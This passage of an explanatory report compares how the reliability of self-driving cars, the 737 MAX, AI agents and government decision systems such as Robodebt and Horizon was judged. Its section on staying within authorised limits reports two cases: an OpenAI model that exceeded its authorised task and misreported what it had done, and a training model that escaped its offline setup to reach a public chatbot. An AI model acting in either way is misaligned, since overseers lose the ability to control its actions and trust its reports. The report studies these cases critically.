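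At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026, but only two are known. If the cars did crash at the human rate, there would be two or fewer fatal crashes about 6 per cent of the time. This suggests a lower death rate but falls just short of the usual standard of proof, and finding a third fatal crash would weaken the evidence. Waymo also says that it has too few miles to report deaths separately. The calculation treats all versions of the software as one system, although about four-fifths of the miles date from after January 2025.

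### Driving that replaced no human trip

Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This equals the number of crashes prevented only if people would otherwise have driven all those miles. The cars drove some of the miles empty between passengers, and some passengers might otherwise have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home.

Waymo's cars have injury crashes at 18 per cent of the human rate, so they reduce the total number of these crashes only if more than 18 per cent of their miles replace human driving. On the IIHS figure for all police-reportable crashes, the threshold is 32 per cent. Even a small service could add some crashes if nearly all of its miles were extra, although Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80 per cent to cause a net increase. Enough passengers probably switched from human-driven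 cars to exceed both thresholds, but none of the three studies measured how many did.

Empty cars also lower the injury rate because nobody inside can be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo, and 81 per cent of those caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when the car was occupied. Empty cars can't explain the whole advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

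### Sensors, boundaries and stages

Waymo's cars use overlapping sensors. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* describes radar on several sides and cameras on the roof. Glare that blinds a camera does not affect radar. But the sensors all feed the same driving software, so the overlap gives little protection when the software makes a wrong decision from good readings.

Waymo also restricts where its cars drive to keep them away from conditions they can't handle, but the restriction can itself create danger. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, a driver trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two passengers complained of back pain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*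 describes the incident in its review of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. Waymo's own safety comparison doesn't cover freeways, and it would exclude this crash anyway because nothing touched the Waymo. The human benchmark follows the same rule, but a machine that stops in unusual places may cause more crashes of this kind than people do.

Most of the 78 crashes appear to have been other people's fault. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. But the descriptions came from Waymo, and in a few cases the car may have braked for no good reason. It is less clear who was at fault when a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The car had braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, and Waymo says a human could not have braked as fast. But the car was 40 feet from a school zone with a limit of 15 miles per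 hour, so a more cautious driver might already have been going slower. Two federal agencies are investigating.

Waymo has expanded in stages. It opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that it carried employees on freeways before paying passengers. Expanding this way exposes fewer people to danger if the software fails in new conditions. Each stage also starts with a short record, because millions of miles on city streets are little evidence of how the cars will perform on freeways.

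Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Hospitals that used the Therac-25 had no comparable duty. However, the order does not require companies to report mileage, and they black out parts of nearly every crash description. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the data were not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

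### Recalls that correct a whole fleet

A recall in the United States is a formal notice of a safety defect. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that the manufacturer must file it even after repairing every vehicle. Some of the Waymo cars had run into chains and gates, and the company had corrected the software in all the recalled cars months before the recall in May 2025. A remote update reaches every car at once, even if the repair is inadequate.

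American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. Some Waymos stopped but set off again too early, according to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated the software in November 2025. Austin's school district listed 19 violations, at least five of them after the update, as BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported. A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the repair had failed. Most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the repair was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

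Waymo had similar trouble with closed freeway lanes. In April 2026, its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in six incidents in Phoenix, and the company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, a clear example of common-cause failure, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the errors to software that failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

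Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, and new software reached all 3,871 affected cars by 29 June. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recorded eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. One of its cars also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

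On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed lanes. Waymo had no repair for this yet, so it kept the cars off freeways. The other concerned police hand signals. A Waymo car had stopped for an officer directing traffic, but something blocked its view of the officer and it did not stay stopped, causing a collision. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

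The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in any crash rate. The published counts also omit how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate. California's regulators instead judged the type of error, which was reasonable because people work behind the cones, and a car at freeway speed could kill several of them before the statistics showed a problem. Their decision is compatible with a good record on city streets, where Waymo's service continued. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) notes that rules adopted in April 2026 allow the department to restrict part of a company's operations in this way.

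As a fleet grows, people hear about more crashes even if the cars are improving. Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### Cruise: the crash and the reports

Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, lost its permission to operate driverless cars in California in October 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her in front of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet, which made her injuries worse. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash.

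Cruise also left the dragging out of its early reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits on 24 October, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation by the company. The department said that Cruise had at first shown it only the video up to the initial stop, which Cruise disputed. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials, but that poor internet connections had interfered and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. Teoh and colleagues cite the consent order that NHTSA imposed in 2024 because Cruise had failed to report the crash fully. Later that year, Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service.

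Cruise's crash record isn't enough to determine whether its cars were less reliable than Waymo's. The IIHS study found 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, but the company had not published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Without that figure, regulators depended heavily on Cruise's own account of each crash. Engineers could change the software that led the car to drag the pedestrian, but regulators still wouldn't know whether to believe Cruise's next report.

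A vehicle that stays still after a crash can also do harm. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot. Understanding AI reports that the car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner after two crashes that killed 346 people, and later allowed it to fly again. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

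A single faulty sensor could therefore start a dangerous sequence:

1. The sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was much too high.
2. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. The pilots used switches on their controls to move the stabiliser back.
4. Five seconds after they stopped, MCAS moved it again, because the sensor reading was still wrong.
5. If the pilots did not correct each movement fully, the stabiliser moved further every time, until they could no longer hold the nose up.

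Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company assumed that if the system activated by mistake, crews would recognise the stabiliser's movement as a familiar fault and react within seconds.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the previous evening and landed safely after switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots to use that procedure and allowed the MAX to keep flying. That December it estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off the motor but could not move the stabiliser by hand at that speed. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose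 down again. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days.

In the redesigned system, MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. As with the flap programs on the Airbus A310, detecting the disagreement is enough, because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required simulator training. It cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months, and European regulators followed in January 2021.

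Boeing had misled its regulator too. In January 2021 it admitted in a criminal case that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The MAX still returned, while Cruise's service ended even though the woman whom its car dragged survived. A more likely explanation than honesty or the number of deaths is that the FAA and foreign regulators could test a specific repair to the MAX themselves, without relying on Boeing's word. Money probably mattered as well, since airlines had hundreds of grounded aircraft and had ordered thousands more, while General Motors could give up on driverless taxis and go on selling cars.

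## Tests of how consistently AI systems make decisions

People can judge the safety of cars and aircraft from crashes, but they mostly have only test scores for the AI systems that now answer customers, write software and read documents. The usual score is average accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right when it tries each one once. Many of these systems run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. A language model can answer the same question differently at different times, so a single attempt at a task is weak evidence of how the next attempt will go.

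### What average accuracy leaves out

Suppose two programs each decide 1,000 benefit claims and get 90 per cent right. Program A gets the same 900 right every time. Program B has a 10 per cent chance of error on each claim in each run. If each program decides every claim five times, A is right all five times on 900 claims, but B on only about 590 (0.9⁵ is 0.59).

Pass^k is the share of tasks that a system completes on all k attempts, while pass@k requires only one success in k attempts. Program B's pass^5 is 59 per cent and its pass@5 is 99.999 per cent, so a developer can make the same program look poor or nearly perfect by choosing the measure.

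A program that gets the same 100 claims wrong every time is consistent but inaccurate, while an inconsistent program can give different answers to people in identical circumstances.

Repeating a question word for word doesn't show what happens when somebody phrases it differently. A claimant who writes "my partner moved out in May" should get the same decision as one who writes "I have lived alone since May".

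If a system can indicate when it is likely to be wrong, an office can pass those cases to a person. A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. A program that is right 80 per cent of the time and always reports 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't show which fifth of the answers to check. Identifying those answers also requires discrimination, which means higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

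### The Princeton study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured these properties in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model as an agent, meaning it could take actions with tools such as a web browser or a booking database.

The agents worked on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24. They then varied the conditions:

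1. They ran every task five times with the same wording, and turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it.
2. They had another model write five rewordings of each task.
3. They made the tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and separately changed the format of the data.
4. They asked each agent, after it had finished, how confident it was.
5. They had a language model look for broken rules, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity.

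One of the twelve measures calculated from the results was consistency of outcome, which is the average of (2p−1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Program B, with its true success rate of 90 per cent, would score only 0.64.

Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed on a second attempt at a task they had already completed, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did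 worse than older ones.

The design of the overall score explains some of the slow rise. Most models already handled tool failures and changed formats almost as well as normal conditions, so those parts of the score had little room to grow. The consistency score also counts variation in cost and in the order of actions, which a customer may not care about. But outcomes were only modestly consistent in every model even when measured separately, so the main finding doesn't depend on the weighting.

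The rewording test may understate the problem because it compares average accuracy before and after the rewording. If new wording turned ten successes into failures and ten failures into successes, the score would still be perfect. The study is also limited by its small number of customer-service tasks and its use of only one agent setup per benchmark.

### What a higher success rate costs

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to a given level. It pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the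 time. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task rather than how long the agent works.

The horizon is much shorter at an 80 per cent success rate than at 50 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 16 hours, according to Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

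METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of the tasks it was using were so hard that the best models failed them. Estimates below that limit are also rough. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

The curve also gives a rough idea of how short tasks would have to be for still higher reliability. Because the curve is logistic, dividing the task length by a fixed factor multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount. For GPT-5, shortening the task from 137 minutes to 25, a factor of 5.5, raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. Dividing by 5.5 again, to under 5 minutes, would raise them to 16:1, or 94 per cent. By the same arithmetic, 99 per cent success would require tasks of about half a minute.

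METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The extrapolation may also overstate the horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the time taken made little difference to how hard the task was for AI. A task that takes a person 5 minutes may therefore be almost as hard for a model as one that takes 25 minutes.

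On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 per cent horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. If each attempt had had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded six times out of six on only about one task in 64.

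Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success threshold has nothing to do with reliable performance. That is a fair criticism of the 16-hour headline figure, but the 80 per cent horizon has grown too, so newer models are more likely to complete a task of any given length. This is compatible with the Princeton findings, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to separate reliability from accuracy. A model can complete more tasks than its predecessor and still be just as inconsistent on the ones it sometimes fails.

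### Splitting a task and voting on each step

Small errors build up over a long task, and one remedy is to divide the task into steps and take a vote on each. Meyerson and colleagues tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asked a language model for each move several times, accepted an answer once it had enough votes, and finished the puzzle without an error.

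A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would make about 1,050 mistakes in a puzzle of about 1.05 million moves. Suppose the model instead answers each move repeatedly until one answer has three votes. A wrong move can then win only when at least three of five answers are wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of that is about one in 100 million for each move, which gives the model a 99 per cent chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake. If the model gets one move in 100 wrong, the same voting method leaves about ten mistakes.

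The errors in the experiment were not fully independent. A few moves needed many more votes than the rest, which suggests that something about those positions repeatedly caused the model to make mistakes. The system reduced this problem by not counting answers that showed warning signs.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well because the positions of the discs contain everything needed to choose the next move, exactly one move is best, and the answers are short enough for a program to compare easily. A conventional program of a few lines can also solve the puzzle, so the experiment is evidence about the method rather than evidence of a new ability. In a benefit claim, one step might be deciding whether two people live together as a couple. If the model misunderstands the legal test, it may give the same wrong answer three times, and that answer would win the vote.

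### Checking answers against a rule

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations in the airline tasks, and ordinary software can catch many of these. For example, if a customer cancels a $420 ticket with a $75 cancellation fee and the agent proposes a $375 refund, a short program can calculate the correct refund of $345 and block the payment.

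If the agent gets the amount right 95 per cent of the time and may try three times, it will fail all three about once in 8,000 cases, provided the attempts are independent. When that happens, the program does not pay the wrong amount and can pass the case to a person.

The program checks only what somebody wrote into it, and a formal proof has the same weakness. If the airline waives the fee after a death in the family and the rule leaves out this exception, the program will block the correct refund and approve the wrong one.

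### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A system can also abstain, leaving a case to a person when it has low confidence in its own answer. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 claims, of which the machine alone would get 100 wrong. Of those errors, 40 are in the tenth of claims where the machine is least confident, 20 in the next tenth, 12 in the third, 14 in the next two tenths combined and 14 in the half where it is most confident. People make errors on 5 per cent of the claims they receive.

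| Claims sent to a person | Machine's errors on the rest | Machine's error rate on the rest | All errors, including people's | All errors if confidence were no guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 60 | 6.7% | 65 | 95 |
| 20% | 40 | 5.0% | 50 | 90 |
| 30% | 28 | 4.0% | 43 | 85 |
| 50% | 14 | 2.8% | 39 | 75 |
| All | 0 | – | 50 | 50 |

The first referrals prevent the most errors. Referring 10 per cent of the claims to people prevents 35 errors, but raising the share from 30 to 50 per cent prevents only 4 more. Referring every claim leads to more errors than referring half, because in this example the machine makes fewer errors than people do on the claims it is most confident about.

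These results depend on discrimination. In the example, a right answer has about an 80 per cent chance of carrying more confidence than a wrong one. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, referring a tenth of the claims would prevent only 5 errors. The Princeton study found no clear progress in discrimination on GAIA's open-ended tasks, so an office would need to measure it on its own cases before relying on abstention. The 5 per cent human error rate may also be optimistic, because claims that are hard for the machine may be hard for people, and reviewers do not always catch a machine's mistakes.

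### Staying within what was authorised

An agent can complete its task and still do something it had no permission to do. If an agent asked to correct one customer's record does so by giving itself access to the whole database, a benchmark based only on the final record will count this as a success. Reliable conduct means staying within authorised limits and accurately reporting what was done. Rabanser and colleagues kept rule violations out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time but causes a disaster in the remaining 1 per cent.

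On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, partly because in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

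Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also improved in that it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. An agent that tries to get round every obstacle will complete more tasks, but it may also bypass restrictions meant to stop it. Training for a higher completion rate could therefore make conduct worse unless the tests also penalise unauthorised actions.

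The press accounts include no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or compare it with models already on sale. An agent's inaccurate reports on its own work are perhaps the more serious fault, since a supervisor who relies on them won't know when to step in.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September had just shown how much independent monitoring matters. A different model, which was supposed to work offline during training, found a way to reach a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

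### From benchmarks to real work

OpenAI has also published figures on how often its agents complete tasks in its own research without human intervention. In October 2026 they completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The results varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the software that serves models to users.

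Naam calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Task lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times greater. His OpenAI figure already allows for some unclear or impossible assignments, but the comparison still mixes two ways of measuring time. METR's human testers had no background knowledge of the tasks, and Naam notes that a specialist might need as little as a tenth of the time, which could explain much of the gap but not all of it.

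The rest probably comes from the tasks themselves. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges: a program can score every answer, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom limited and mistakes are rarely punished. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. At OpenAI, work that agents appeared to have finished could still contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

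Decisions without an agreed answer are even harder to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's staff could examine each design, but an office that uses an AI system to clear a backlog of claims will not re-examine every decision. Unless it checks a random sample, it will mainly learn of errors that claimants notice and report.

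## Official inquiries into failed government decision systems

Public bodies in Australia, Britain and the Netherlands used computer systems to conclude that large numbers of people owed money, when many of them owed nothing. Those affected complained early, but the people with the power to stop the practice took between four and twenty years to do so. Because the official inquiries that followed could compel witnesses to testify, their reports describe in unusual detail how program errors came to affect people and why nobody corrected them.

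### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme to find benefit claimants who had been overpaid. Claimants reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services every fortnight, but the tax office often had only one total for the year. If the two records did not match and the claimant did not produce payslips or other proof, the department recalculated the benefit by income averaging, which meant dividing the annual total evenly among the fortnights.

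Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. A woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and lawfully claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights.

1. The tax record shows A$26,000 for a year of 26 fortnights.
2. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.
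3. With earnings of A$1,000, her benefit would have been A$50, because half of A$900 comes off.
4. She received A$500, so the program finds an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all.

Her true debt is zero. Averaging also goes wrong for people who claim all year and work on and off. If she earns A$2,000 every second fortnight and reports it correctly, she gets the full benefit in 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, a total of A$6,500. Averaging would allow her only A$50 in each of the 26 fortnights, or A$1,300, creating a debt of A$5,200. The method is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly change. Peter Whiteford, who analysed it for the later inquiry, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, that this excludes many casual workers, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the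 tax year.

Officials had used averaging before, but mostly as a reason to investigate further, for example by asking an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, claimants had to do that work themselves to disprove the debt. The department could also carry out as many as 20,000 reviews a week, up from about 20,000 a year.

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That sum does not measure how much the department overcharged, because some of these people had probably received too much. Nobody can say how many, because the department never obtained the fortnightly figures that a lawful calculation needed. Mothers of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the inquiry, according to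 Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

The inquiry was a royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. She heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). She found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, and that the proposal ministers received in 2015 omitted this advice. Officials later misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, about the advice. When claimants went to the press, the office of the minister, Alan Tudge, gave journalists details from their files. Holmes called his use of such information an abuse of power.

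Claimants who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that the first tier of the appeals tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases. Those decisions were unpublished and not binding in other cases. An appeal by the department would have produced a binding ruling, but it did not appeal. It could therefore cancel one person's debt and keep using the same method for everyone else, which matters for any claim that a right of appeal makes a system safe.

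Court action ended the scheme. Deanna Amato, with the help of a legal aid lawyer, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had no lawful basis. In 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. The settlement provided A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds. The claimants' lawyers later used evidence from the royal commission to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

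Holmes delivered her report in July 2023. She called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", words that the prime minister repeated (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In a sealed chapter, she referred individuals for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, two of them heads of departments, had broken the service's code of conduct. The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate the people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025.

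### Horizon in the British Post Office

Most British post offices are small shops run by self-employed subpostmasters. From 1999, subpostmasters had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system from the Japanese company Fujitsu. They entered each sale and delivery of cash, and Horizon calculated how much money the branch should hold. If the till held less, the Post Office treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt.

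Horizon sometimes miscalculated how much cash a branch should hold. In 2015, a subpostmaster recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash at a Scottish outreach branch. When the screen did not respond, she pressed the key again, and Horizon entered the delivery four times. Its records then showed £32,000 instead of £8,000, creating an apparent shortfall of £24,000 although no money was missing. Horizon had other faults too, and Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

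A subpostmaster whose Horizon accounts showed a shortfall could pay it from her own savings or sign off accounts she knew to be wrong, which is a crime. The Post Office could prosecute in its own name and often did. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reports that about 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were wrongfully prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* gives the same figure for people prosecuted, including 50 to 60 who were not convicted, and adds that 236 went to prison. Lower counts of about 700 usually cover only the cases the Post Office brought itself.

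The rise in convictions was itself good reason for the Post Office to examine the Horizon software. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) compares more than 900 convictions after 1999 with 90 in the eleven years before, and most of those 90 also followed Horizon's first use in 1996. The average rose from about 8 a year to about 56. Better accounting might have uncovered some real theft that paper records had hidden, but this was a sevenfold rise among people the Post Office had vetted.

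Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon software, concluded that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the first version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Helpline staff often told subpostmasters, falsely, that nobody else had such problems, which kept people with the same fault from finding one another.

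Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, gradually organised a group of subpostmasters, and more than 500 of its members sued the Post Office. The Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees, but the judge, Peter Fraser, still ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The case gained public attention in January 2024, when more than 10 million people watched a television drama about it. Parliament passed an Act that year to quash most of the remaining convictions at once, which had never happened before in Britain.

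Williams has published one volume, in July 2025, on the human cost and the compensation. He found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they went through; another ten had tried. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists what executives knew and how the Post Office built its prosecutions among the whole inquiry's themes. Williams's final report has been delayed several times and should now appear early in 2027, according to UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*. Post Office Scandal complains in *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* that the delay also holds up the criminal investigation, because the police are waiting for the report. The police have 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution by late November 2026 (Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects'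 in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*).

By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants and had settled 87 per cent of the Horizon claims it had received, according to *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Most of the people paid had lost money or their branch but had never been convicted. The department has also set up an investigation into the software that some branches used before Horizon, including Capture, a 1990s program that ran from floppy disks. The Post Office is opposing the first appeal against a conviction that relied on Capture. The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

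### The presumption that computers work correctly

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records as evidence. The Post Office was among those who wanted the section repealed, arguing that sound prosecutions might fail over a technicality. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, agreed, and Parliament later repealed it, according to the Law Gazette. Courts then presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless someone produced evidence that it had not.

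A defendant can rebut the presumption that a computer was working correctly, but in practice she needs error logs and expert help to do so. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office and Fujitsu had the logs.

The presumption also answers the wrong question. Suppose a system keeps the accounts of 10,000 branches, and each month produces a large false shortfall in one branch out of 2,000. Theft causes a real one equally often. The system's accounts are free of false shortfalls 99.95 per cent of the time, so it is natural to call it reliable. But investigators see only the ten branches with a shortfall, and in five of them nobody has stolen anything. A court needs to know how often a reported shortfall is false, which depends on how common theft is as well as on how often the computer fails. (These figures are invented; nobody knows the real ones for Horizon.)

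How much the presumption contributed to the convictions is less clear than campaigners sometimes suggest. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it, but accepts that it may in effect have reversed the burden of proof. The Post Office bankrupted Lee Castleton through a civil court, and Mayer Brown notes that civil law dropped its own version of section 69 in 1995 and never adopted a presumption in its place. Castleton still could not show what was wrong with the system. Repealing the presumption without also giving defendants access to the logs would probably have changed little for him.

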